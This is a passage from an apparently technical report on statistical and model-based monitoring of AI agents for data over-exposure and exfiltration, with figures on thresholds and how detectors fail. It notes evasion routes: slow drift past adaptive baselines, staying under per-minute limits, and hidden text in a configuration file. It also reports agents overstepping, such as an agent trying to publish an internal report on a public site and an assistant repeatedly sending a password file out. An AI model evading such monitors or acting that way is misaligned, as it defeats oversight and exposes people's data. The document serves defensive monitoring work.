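The compression on line 7 is a sign of staging, although the data is still inside the company. Line 8 records the file leaving, 2.6 seconds after the export began. A network monitor would have recorded only this last step, as 300 kilobytes sent through the company's usual email service. A log in OpenTelemetry's default format could have named the tool on all eight lines but would have left out the record counts, the page numbers and the outside address.

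## Setting baselines and thresholds

The session that exported 600 customers' records over one bill is easy to judge, but most sessions that read a lot of data are less clear. To judge those, a monitor needs a baseline and a threshold. A *baseline* is a statistical description of what a given kind of agent does in ordinary sessions. A *threshold* is the point beyond which the monitor acts.

Security researchers were working on this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1980, James P. Anderson suggested that an "abnormal volume of data reference" might be one sign that an intruder was using someone else's account. He added that "abnormal" implies some notion of what is normal for a given user. Axelsson (1999) quotes the passage in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

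### From recorded sessions to a limit

The company should first group its sessions by agent and type of task. Suppose the support agent handles 5,000 sessions a day, 100 of them for business customers and the rest for households. Only five sessions read more than 150 records, and all five are for businesses. A single limit of 150 would stop one in 20 business sessions and no household sessions. With two groups, the company could set a higher limit for businesses and a lower one for households. As with the row filter, each session's group label should come from the ticketing system, not the model.

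In a very small group, one odd session can move a high percentile a long way. The company would record 3,000 business sessions in 30 days, and only three of them would lie above the group's 99.9th percentile. About 30 would lie above the 99th percentile, so that limit would be much steadier. Splitting a group is worthwhile only if the data volumes of the resulting groups really differ.

Next, the company collects data from ordinary sessions and removes known incidents, tests and approved migrations. Somebody should also read a sample of the remaining sessions, because common reads may still be unnecessary. If the support agent's instructions lead it to open the record of every customer with the same surname, the baseline will include those extra reads from the first day, and no threshold based on it will flag them. A person who checked 100 sessions for records the tickets didn't need would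 probably notice the extra reads.

The company then chooses what to count. It can count the total records retrieved in a session to detect a bulk export, or the number of different customers to detect a search through the customer table. The monitor must be able to calculate the chosen count while the session is still running.

To set the threshold, the company decides how many false alarms it can accept and finds the limit that produces that many. If it can accept five a day, the support agent's limit is the 99.9th percentile, or 150 records. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this method for detectors of changes in a model's performance over a long conversation. It picks the most sensitive setting that keeps the alarm rate on unchanged conversations within a chosen level, and doesn't use the changed ones to set it. The method therefore suits a company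 that has never had a mass download, because it doesn't need examples of one.

The false-alarm rate in that method applies to a whole conversation, however many times the detector checks it. If a monitor instead applies a 0.1% rate to each check, and checks once a minute, it could wrongly flag up to 2% of 20-minute support sessions. At 5,000 sessions a day, that would be up to 100 false alarms instead of five.

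Finally, the company should test the limit on a later week of data that it didn't use to set the limit. If a limit meant to flag five sessions a day flags 20, either the work has changed or the original sample was too small.

### Why quantiles suit skewed volumes

A common way to set a limit is to take the average and add three standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread around the average. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity and accountability for agents, an agent's response time averages 200 milliseconds over 30 days, with a standard deviation of 15. The system therefore allows a difference of up to 45 milliseconds from the average. A reading of 280 milliseconds raises an alert, but the paper acknowledges that a difference of 30 milliseconds would pass.

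This works well for values that follow a bell curve, where only about one in 740 lies above the limit. The number of records an agent reads doesn't follow one, because most tickets need a few records and some need many. If the support agent's sessions followed a bell curve with their median of 12 and 99th percentile of 60, about 28% would read a negative number of records, which is impossible. A session would also pass 150 records only about once in 50,000 years, but about five do every day.

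The standard deviation is also very sensitive to extreme values. Suppose the company's 30 days of baseline data included one full export that nobody noticed. That single session among 150,000 would raise the standard deviation to more than 500 records and the limit to more than 1,500. If an attacker had made that export, they could then take more records per session without exceeding the limit.

A quantile limit avoids both problems. A quantile is the value below which a given share of sessions fall, so one session in 1,000 exceeds the 99.9th percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution. One forgotten export would hardly move the limit, because the export counts as one large session whether it read 200 records or 200,000.

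Usage can be more skewed for real agents than for the invented support agent. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile in January 2026 was over 45 minutes, about 60 times as long. The same ratio for the support agent's records is 12.5. Anthropic measured time, not data, but an agent that works 60 times as long will often read much more.

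### Fixed limits, quantile limits and adaptive bands

| Type of limit | Where the number comes from | Ready on the first day? | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Somebody's judgement of what the task needs | Yes | It goes out of date or counts the wrong thing |
| Quantile limit | Past sessions, recalculated when somebody decides to | No | Rare tasks provide too little data |
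| Adaptive band | Recent activity, recalculated continuously | No | It comes to accept gradual misuse |

*ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, uses fixed limits that operators can change. By default, it raises one part of a session's risk score when the agent makes 10 calls to the same tool within five seconds, 20 calls to the same tool within a minute, or 60 calls of any kind within a minute. The support agent, exporting at full speed, would reach the first limit in about two seconds, after collecting 2,000 records. But if it made 19 export calls a minute, it would stay under all three limits and still collect 76,000 records in a 20-minute session, so a fixed limit for this agent should count records instead of calls.

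Fixed limits are easy to explain to the people they stop, and an attacker can't shift them by gradually increasing their misuse. A quantile limit that changes only when a person approves the new number has some of that stability too.

An adaptive band is a range of expected values that software keeps recalculating. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* describes a band that is calculated from up to two weeks of data and reflects hourly, daily and weekly patterns. The user sets its width. If support sessions are busier on Mondays, the band can be higher that day without anyone writing a rule. In its guidance on agents, AWS says that such baselines cause fewer false alarms than static thresholds, and the summary of its work with the SANS Institute calls for "living baselines that adapt as agents evolve".

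However, a band adapts to misuse as readily as to legitimate growth. AWS presents the band's ability to follow a slow, long-term trend as an advantage, because nobody has to adjust the alarm by hand. That is sensible for server load but risky for access to customer data. Suppose the support agent's limit is always the 99.9th percentile of the previous two weeks, and a flawed instruction makes every session read 10% more each week. After 12 weeks the limit will have risen from 150 records to more than 400, with hardly more flags than usual.

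Sustained unusual activity can become part of the baseline much faster if the window is short. One of AWS's examples of a custom band adds three standard deviations to the median of the past 60 minutes. If a measurement jumps and stays high, the new level makes up most of the window after half an hour, and the median moves up to it. The standard deviation starts rising even sooner. The alarm may then stop while the unusual activity continues.

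An attacker may deliberately teach a self-learning system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. The longer version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* lists this among the problems of such systems. It can also happen without an attacker. The coding assistant that sent the same file of passwords to an outside service in ten sessions over three weeks would have made reading that file part of its own baseline.

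The best protection is a fixed ceiling above the adaptive band, such as the session's data budget. The company can also leave flagged sessions out of the training data until someone has reviewed them. Excluding them permanently would discard the largest sessions at every update, including legitimate ones, and the limit would keep falling until it blocked ordinary work.

### Adding up small excesses

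A limit on records per minute applies to each minute separately, so an agent can stay just below it for a whole session. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up small excesses over the normal rate. In lecture slides on process control, Bourazas explains that judging each observation alone works for large, abrupt changes but ignores recent history that would reveal a small, persistent change much sooner.

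After each minute, the monitor calculates

> *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*. Here *x*ₜ is the number of records the session read in minute *t*, *μ* is the ordinary average and *k* is the excess over the average that the company tolerates. *S*ₜ is the excess accumulated so far, starting from zero, and *h* is the level that triggers the alarm. The total can't fall below zero. Without that rule, an agent that had been idle for ten minutes would have built up credit for a later download.

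For the support agent, let *μ* be 1 record, *k* be 2 and *h* be 30. A session that reads a steady 8 records a minute then adds 8 − 1 − 2 = 5 to the sum every minute. The sum reaches 30 in minute 6 and 35 in minute 7, when it exceeds *h* and the alarm goes off. By then the agent has read 56 records. A limit of 20 records a minute would never trigger, and the agent would read 160 by the end of the session.

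| Steady pace, records a minute | Alarm | Records read by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never | 60 by the end of the session |
| 4 | Not within 20 minutes | 80 by the end of the session |
| 5 | Minute 16 | 80 |
| 8 | Minute 7 | 56 |
| 20 | Minute 2 | 40 |
| 40 | Minute 1 | 40 |

This test cannot detect an agent that never reads more than 3 records a minute. It is also too slow for exports because it updates the sum only once a minute, and an export at full speed would collect 60,000 records before the first minute was over. For the export call, the monitor should update the sum before releasing each page. The first page of 200 records would take the sum past 30.

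The test also stops ordinary work. With these settings, it will flag any session of up to 20 minutes that reads more than 90 records, and may flag one that reads 34 all at once. It will certainly flag more than five sessions a day. The company can raise *h* to flag fewer sessions, but the alarm will come later. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies the same test to systems of several agents, finds that the delay grows at most linearly with the threshold. If *h* is 60, the session reading 8 records a minute triggers the alarm in minute 13, after 104 records.

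SAS, which makes statistical software, describes choosing *h* and *k* by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. The run length should be long while the process is on target and short after a change. The usual choice for *k* is half the increase one wants to detect, so a *k* of 2 suits a rise from 1 record a minute to 5. Published tables give the run lengths for various settings, but many assume independent values that follow a bell curve, whereas an agent's reads come in bursts. It would be safer to replay a month of recorded sessions and see how many trigger the alarm.

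Such a replay might show that for short sessions, such as a 20-minute run, a simple total works nearly as well as the test. With *h* at 90, the test would flag every session above 150 records and some smaller ones with bursts, so it would still produce at least as many wrongful flags as a plain limit of 150. It would now flag the session reading 8 records a minute only in minute 19, the same minute its total passes 150.

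The cumulative sum is more useful where the count has no natural end. A user who opens tickets for years will eventually pass any fixed total, even if every ticket is innocent, and so will an agent that runs for days without stopping. The cumulative sum subtracts the expected amount every day, so only a lasting excess adds up.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* also adjusts the threshold *h* automatically so that, if nothing has changed, the long-run share of steps with an alarm settles at a chosen level. This keeps the number of false alarms predictable. But to hold that share constant, the threshold has to rise if misuse becomes frequent, so it can adapt to misuse just as an adaptive band can.

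### One real download in 250,000 sessions

Most flags will be wrong if real mass downloads are rare, however carefully a company sets its threshold. People tend to overlook this, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

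The earlier cost calculation assumed one attempted export a year. Suppose instead that the support agent has one true mass download in 250,000 sessions, or about one every 50 days. A limit of 150 records flags one ordinary session in 1,000. Over those 50 days it therefore produces 250 wrongful flags and one correct one, so about 0.4% of flags are correct. In general,

> chance that a flag is correct = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

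where *b* is the share of sessions that are mass downloads, *d* is the share of those that the monitor flags, and *f* is the share of ordinary sessions that it flags. Here *b* is 1 in 250,000, *d* is 1 and *f* is 1 in 1,000.

Only a lower *f* can improve this figure, because detection (*d*) is already perfect. For half the flags to be correct, the limit would have to flag just one ordinary session in 250,000. A month of data contains only 150,000 sessions, so the company couldn't work out where that limit lies.

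Axelsson reached a similar result for a small computer network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls only to about 58%. But if it wrongly flags one event in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. The anomaly detectors for which he found results had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than his requirement.

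He admits that his estimate of two intrusions a day was a guess, and the detectors he reviewed are now more than 25 years old, but the arithmetic still holds. He also cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations and paper mills stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. He knew of no such experiments in computer security.

The most effective remedy is to require a second signal. Suppose the monitor flags a session only if it passes 150 records and also steps through customer numbers in order. If 1% of ordinary large sessions step through the numbers this way, wrongful flags fall from 250 to 2.5 for each true one, and the share of correct flags rises from 0.4% to about 29%.

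That is a huge improvement from one extra condition, and it depends on several assumptions:

- **Every mass download passes 150 records.** One that an attacker spreads over many sessions may not.
- **Every mass download shows the second signal.** If only half do, the monitor misses the other half, and the share of correct flags falls to about 17%.
- **There really is one mass download in 250,000 sessions.** If there is one in 2.5 million, only about 4% of flags are correct.
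- **The two signals are independent in ordinary sessions.** A large session must be no more likely than a small one to show the second signal.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the two signals, a large volume of data and a run of consecutive customer numbers, are independent. A business customer with 180 accounts can cause both. If 1% of all ordinary sessions show the second signal but 20% of the large ones do, the monitor produces 50 wrongful flags for each correct one, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. The company must therefore measure how often the second signal appears among large sessions, because multiplying two rates measured across all sessions would make the monitor seem much more accurate than it is.

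One month of data is too little to measure this rate well. The support agent has about 150 large sessions in 30 days, and at a rate of 1%, only one or two of them would show the second signal. A count that low is also compatible with a true rate as high as 4%, which would mean ten false flags for each correct one. The 29% is better treated as an optimistic estimate until the company has several months of data.

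Additional signals reduce false alarms only if the monitor requires them together before flagging a session. Many security teams add rules over the years and let any one of them raise a flag. If there are 5,000 ordinary sessions a day and ten rules each flag a different 0.1% of them, the monitor flags 50 sessions a day, compared with five under a single rule.

The company can also reduce false positives by studying them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues for analysing false positives as deeply as true ones, which is quite feasible with 250 in 50 days. If 200 of them came from businesses with many accounts, a separate limit for those businesses could leave only 50, and the share of correct flags would rise roughly fivefold even without a second signal.

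*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also warns that acting on every signal is costly when few users are attackers, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. Waiting makes sense for a session that reads 8 records a minute, but a 200-second export would finish copying the database before the evidence improved much.

How much wrongful flags matter depends on how the monitor responds to them. Under the earlier cost rule, a 0.4% chance easily justifies pausing one session, which costs $50, but not stopping the whole agent, which costs $20,000 and requires a chance of about 1%. With the second signal, even the pessimistic estimate of 2% would justify stopping the agent, unless pausing the one session would already prevent the loss.

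### The first 30 days

The SANS Institute and AWS advise companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security points out the drawback that these high-risk agents are running during that period, before the rules are tuned.

Thirty days is a reasonable default, but the right period depends on how busy the agent is. The support agent runs 5,000 sessions on its first day, and about 50 of them lie above the 99th percentile, which is enough to set a provisional limit that evening. The company needs the rest of the month mainly to see how weekends and billing dates differ from ordinary days. An agent that runs ten sessions a day will have only 300 after 30 days. Even if none of those reads more than 500 records, up to 1% of the agent's sessions might exceed that number in the long run, and the company knows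 almost nothing about the 99.9th percentile.

AWS's adaptive band can start sooner. AWS recommends at least three days of data for the best result, and notes that the model is only as good as its training data. Three days that include an undetected download or a long weekend will give a poor baseline.

Until an agent has a history, the company can rely on limits that don't need one, above all the data budget. Some content rules also work without a history. *ClawSentry* gives its highest risk rating to a dangerous tool acting on a credential, no matter how many times the agent has done it before. The company can also run a new agent on 1,000 closed tickets with a read-only copy of the database and measure how much it reads. This will show roughly how much data the work requires, although the tickets won't include instructions that attackers plant later.

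The number of customer records that human staff opened per ticket is another useful starting point, but their speed is not, because an agent may open in ten seconds what took a person ten minutes. If the company borrows a similar agent's baseline, it should favor the lower limit and let a person approve exceptions, since people will depend on fewer sessions in the first weeks.

### When ordinary work changes

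Some changes recur on a schedule. Suppose every support session reads twice as many records on the monthly billing day. Every session that would normally read more than 75 records then passes the threshold of 150, so the number of wrongful flags rises from five to between five and 50. AWS's band doesn't learn monthly patterns, and its training data, which covers at most two weeks, often won't include the last billing day. AWS lets users exclude unusual periods from training, which keeps the band accurate for ordinary days but doesn't prevent wrongful flags on the next billing day.

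A separate limit for month-end works better. A 30-day baseline contains only one month-end, so the first limit will be partly guesswork, but it should improve over the year. It should apply only to the agents and tasks that are busier then, because relaxing every limit at month-end gives a patient attacker an obvious date to choose.

A baseline describes a combination of model, instructions and tools, and the company can also alter how much the agent reads by changing any of them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several places where a deployed system can drift, including the users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy. If a search tool starts returning 20 matches instead of 10, the support agent's counts will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

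The median may not reveal a change in the longest sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work in Anthropic's data nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 at the 99.9th percentile, while the median hardly moved. A company that checked only the median would have missed this increase, even though it affected the sessions closest to its limit.

The company should therefore treat a new model or a substantially new prompt as a new agent. It can give the new version 5% of the tickets at first (250 sessions a day) and keep the old limit in place. After four days it will have 1,000 sessions, of which about ten should read more than 60 records. If 30 do, the increase is almost certainly real. Before raising the limit, the company has to check that the new version is reading more because it handles harder tickets, and not because it opens records it doesn't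 need.

Slow changes are harder to notice because no particular day looks different. One way to catch them is to keep the original average and run a cumulative sum against it every week. The support agent reads about 20 records a session on average, so *μ* stays at 20, with *k* at 1 and *h* at 5. If sessions read 10% more each week, the weekly averages are 22.0, 24.2 and 26.6, and the sum goes from 1.0 to 4.2 to 9.8. The alarm comes in the third week, whereas the adaptive limit was still rising without an alarm in the twelfth. An alert to a person is enough here, because a gradual trend doesn't require software to stop a session within seconds.

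## Judging sequences of actions against the task

A baseline describes how much an agent usually reads, but an agent can read an ordinary amount of data for no good reason. If the support agent opens the records of 12 strangers while answering a question about one bill, the number of records it opens is the median. To notice this, a monitor has to compare the agent's calls, in order, with what the task requires. It can learn the requirements from past sessions, written rules, the user's request or a language model that reads the session. An attacker can mislead a monitor that uses any of these sources, so a company shouldn't rely on one alone.

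### Learning the normal order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns which tools an agent normally calls, in what order and under what conditions. The detector needs only the gateway's log of calls and results, not the agent's instructions or reasoning.

One test agent takes a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. It always records and analyses the symptoms before it consults a department, so the software ranks those steps above the departments. The agent may consult departments such as orthopaedics and psychiatry in any order, so the software gives all departments the same rank. The software then splits each session into short units, such as "record symptoms, analyse them, consult orthopaedics". A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that patients sent to orthopaedics had knee or arm pain.

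For a new session, the detector first checks whether past sessions contained the same units. If they did, it checks the conditions. A session that consults a department before recording any symptoms fails the first check because its actions are in the wrong order. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the check on conditions.

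Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for this agent, and the same numbers for one that files purchase requests. Half the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar order, and half had a familiar order with wrong details. The rates they report for the clinic agent work out to these counts:

| Version of the detector | Abnormal sessions caught, of 300 | Normal sessions flagged, of 300 |
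|---|---|---|
| Language model alone (DeepSeek-V3) | 233 | 15 |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 289 | 10 |
| The same, without splitting sessions into units | 271 | 146 |
| The same, without conditions | 275 | 31 |
| TraceAegis with a smaller model (Gemma 3 27B) | 280 | 108 |

Splitting the sessions matters most. Without it, the detector flags nearly half of all normal sessions, because patients with different combinations of symptoms rarely produce identical sequences. The choice of model matters nearly as much. For the purchasing agent, the version with DeepSeek-V3 flagged about 7% of normal sessions (21 of 300).

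Liu and colleagues also tried the detector at a technology company whose staff attacked one of its agents. The detector caught 132 of 140 sessions with a manipulated sequence. In one of these sessions, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe. This is better evidence than the generated sessions, although the test did not measure false alarms.

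For the support agent, the detector would probably flag an export that follows a refused read, because few ordinary sessions contain that sequence. It might not flag 150 single lookups in a row, since each is a familiar step, unless it had also learned that the customer looked up should match the ticket. A new kind of legitimate task would look abnormal until the company added examples of it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes another drawback, that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario.

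### Writing the order down as rules

A company that already knows the correct sequence of actions can write it down as rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks such rules before each tool call runs. Under one rule, a shop's customer service agent can read an order's details only after it has successfully looked up the user by email, and only if the order exists and belongs to that user.

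When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the list of calls made so far and translates the list and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks them. If the call breaks a rule, the model has to produce a different call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. Without protection, an agent running the open model Qwen3-32B obeyed every rule in 38% of the retail tasks. That rose to 77% with DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a written policy, 84% with an earlier rule system called AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C.

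The 100% obedience rate is to be expected, because Agent-C releases only calls that satisfy the rules used to define obedience. The more useful result is that the agent completed 53% of the retail tasks within the rules, compared with 26% without protection. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, the share rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. However, protection increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds, a delay that a customer would notice.

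The support agent could have this rule:

> Before an export, the ticketing system must link the session's ticket to a customer, and the export must request only that customer's records.

In the session about customer 48213's bill, the check would allow the lookup and the surname search. It would block the first export call, which is for page 1 of the whole customer table, so the session would end with 10 records instead of 610. An approved migration needs a different condition, such as a job number that a person has authorised.

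The rule doesn't cover single lookups, so the agent could still collect records one at a time until it ran out of budget. Extending the rule to lookups would block the surname search and much other ordinary work. A rule is easiest to write for a powerful tool that the agent seldom needs, such as the export tool.

### Following data through an agent's commands

Rules about named tools work less well for an agent that runs commands on a computer, because one command can start a program that reads and sends files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It observes what the command does, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, then either makes the changes permanent and releases the requests, or discards everything.

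Tether also labels files, and copies inherit the labels. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file and then uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and refuses the second because the file is now labeled confidential. Extra copying steps don't remove the label.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two collections of programming and system administration tasks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. Fifty of the wrongly stopped sessions involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 involved outside addresses that the task hadn't listed. The other 17 were stopped because of commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens confidential files even if no one wants their contents.

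That false-alarm rate is low for this kind of monitor. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors of recorded sessions flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. But Sistla and colleagues tested their rules on benchmark sessions and corrected the rules that blocked too much, so false alarms will probably be more common on unfamiliar work.

The test also left out sessions with actions that Tether can't track, including database queries. Tether can block an agent's connection to a database, but it can't detect which records a query returned. Since the support agent does nearly all its work through such queries, Tether would be a poor choice for limiting what that agent reads. It would be more useful for a coding agent, or for stopping the support agent from emailing a file made from exported records.

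### Predicting where a session is heading

Rules take effect when an agent tries something forbidden. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) aims to intervene earlier by estimating the chance that a session will eventually reach an unsafe state.

An expert first chooses some yes-or-no facts about a session, and each combination of answers is a state. The software then counts how often past sessions moved from one state to another:

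> chance of moving from state *i* to state *j* = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the total number of recorded moves out of *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of different moves possible from *i*. Adding 1 keeps possible but unrecorded moves from getting a chance of zero. In this model, called a Markov chain, the chance of each move depends only on the current state, not on how the session got there. The software uses these chances to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

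Suppose the company counts passing 150 records as unsafe for the support agent. About 50 sessions a day pass 60 records and five of them go on to pass 150, so a session that has just passed 60 has about a 90% chance of staying safe. If the monitor intervenes whenever that chance is below 95%, it would intervene in all 50 sessions, 45 of them unnecessarily. With a threshold of 85%, it would give no warning. More facts about each session, such as whether the agent has just had a request refused, might help distinguish the five unsafe sessions from the other 45.

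The experiments by Wang and colleagues show the same difficulty. In a driving simulator, with a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. At a threshold of 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 70%, the longest warning increased to 38.66 seconds, but every safe drive set off the alarm.

In another test, a simulated household robot controlled by a language model did something unsafe in 41% of runs and completed 59% of its tasks without monitoring. Stopping it whenever the chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10%. When the monitor instead described the risk to the model and let it continue, 14% of runs were unsafe and it completed 48% of its tasks. A warning seems a much better first response than a stop, at least when the model isn't following an attacker's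 instructions.

With the probabilities worked out in advance, each check on the household robot took only 5 to 50 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 recorded runs, although they calculated that guaranteeing accuracy would require at least 185. The support agent would have that many sessions within an hour.

Neither simulator involves data access. *SafetyDrift* (2026) applies a similar model to agents that handle customer data. Its states describe what the agent has read, what it can do and whether it could undo its actions. The model detected 94.7% of violations an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe sessions. Several steps' notice would help if the agent read customer records, saved them to a file and then sent the file out. A bulk export gives little notice, because one call can take the support agent from 10 records to 210.

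### Comparing the data sent with the request

None of these methods directly measures how much of the data was unnecessary. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define what they call data over-exposure:

> over-exposed data = (data sent − (data the task needs ∪ data the user asked to send)) ∩ data retrieved

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set, and ∩ means only what is in both. If a user asks an agent to email a payment date and amount to an auditor, and the agent sends the whole transaction record, the card number and security code are over-exposed. A field the user didn't mention, such as the auditor's address, doesn't count as over-exposed if the email tool requires it.

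AgentRaft tests agents before release. It maps the routes data could take from tools that read private information to tools that send information out, and writes requests that should make the agent follow each route. It then runs the agent and tracks every data field. Three language models vote on whether the task needed each field that the user didn't ask to send.

Lin and colleagues built four agents from common tools, found 608 such routes and tested each with five requests. Over-exposure occurred at least once on 347 routes (57%) and in 38% of individual requests. The 38% figure is a better guide to how often these agents sent too much data. The paper also reports that 65% of the fields sent were unnecessary, but this covers only the requests in which over-exposure occurred.

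Having three models vote greatly improved the judgement of what a task needs. On a sample from one of the four agents, each model alone wrongly flagged 32 to 42 of 94 necessary fields, while the three together wrongly flagged only 4. Across samples from all four agents, the vote wrongly flagged 16 of 332 necessary fields and missed 11 of 629 unnecessary ones. Detection took about 11 seconds a request, including the time to run the agent, which is acceptable in testing but too slow to run on every call in a live session.

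The definition counts data that the agent sends on, so it would not flag the session about customer 48213's bill until the agent emailed the compressed file. Replacing "data sent" with "data read" would make it a measure of over-reach and flag the first export page. A live monitor would also have to work out what the user wanted. Lin and colleagues wrote the requests themselves, so they knew which fields each one covered, but a real customer may write only that a bill looks wrong.

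### A language model that judges each action

A language model can judge what an unclear request permits. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses one this way instead of asking the user to approve each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judging model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. The model first decides quickly whether to allow an action, and is told to block it if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it considers it again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second decision is final.

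Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision. This precaution seems sensible, since *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treated an agent's confident claims of success as evidence of success. Hiding the results protects the judge from instructions planted in files and web pages.

The design makes auto mode unsuitable for counting records. The judge cannot distinguish a query that returned one customer from one that returned 200, and tools that only read files bypass it. An agent could therefore read far too much data without the judge checking any of its calls. Auto mode is better suited to stopping exfiltration. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

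Anthropic tested the judge on real activity, which is unusual in this field. The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls made by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The quick check alone would have missed fewer of both kinds but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the employees' calls.

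The 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks is per call, so the share of sessions with at least one is higher. If every support session made 20 calls that the judge had to check, and the judge's errors were independent, about 7.7% of sessions, or 385 a day, would have at least one wrongful block. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent try another approach after a refusal, and stops it only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

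Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a refusal. Some of those refusals will have been correct. The announcement also describes a coding study in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

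Outside tests have been less favourable. Sistla and colleagues ran auto mode on the sessions they used for Tether, and it caught 91.6% of attacks while wrongly stopping 9.7% of harmless sessions. Giving it their written rules reduced the wrongful stops to 3.5%, but it then caught slightly fewer attacks. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a staged test in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went too far. The test varied how specific the user's instruction was. Auto mode didn't consult the judge on 93 of the 253 actions examined. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own analysis. In most of the misses it examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

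### Cheaper and slower judges

A judge delays every call it checks. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports delays of 556 to 734 milliseconds for language models and 32 milliseconds for its own small model, which is trained on sequences of actions. Whether the slower judges are fast enough for real-time use depends on the agent, although the paper considers them unsuitable. A support session that reads about one record a minute can easily wait 0.7 seconds for each. If the judge checked the export calls only after they ran, however, the agent could take more than 700 records before the first verdict.

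Companies can save money by consulting the judge only when a simple rule finds something suspicious. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compared the two approaches on a set of staged tasks:

| When the judge runs | Unsafe sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trigger rules | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| When untuned rules trigger it | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
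| When tuned rules trigger it | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

Companies pay for the tokens, or pieces of text, that a model processes. Good trigger rules cut this cost by about 70% and halved the false alarms, but missed about one more in every 11 unsafe sessions. Poor rules missed most of the unsafe sessions and slightly increased the false alarms, so a company has to test its triggers as carefully as it tests the judge.

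OpenAI has used a judge on a much larger scale, but only after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the judge reviewed tens of millions of the company's internal coding sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to investigate. The judge also flagged every case that employees had reported, though this is weak evidence of how well it detects cases that nobody noticed. A review after the fact can find patterns across sessions, as Hugging Face's did when it combined several weak signals, but it can't prevent a fast data export.

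### Products that infer the user's purpose

Some vendors now sell this kind of judgement as data loss prevention for agents. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, Bedrock Data's product infers the business purpose behind a user's request. It checks each action against that purpose, the company's policy and the agent's earlier actions, and then reviews the whole session. It can alert the security team, hide sensitive data or block the action.

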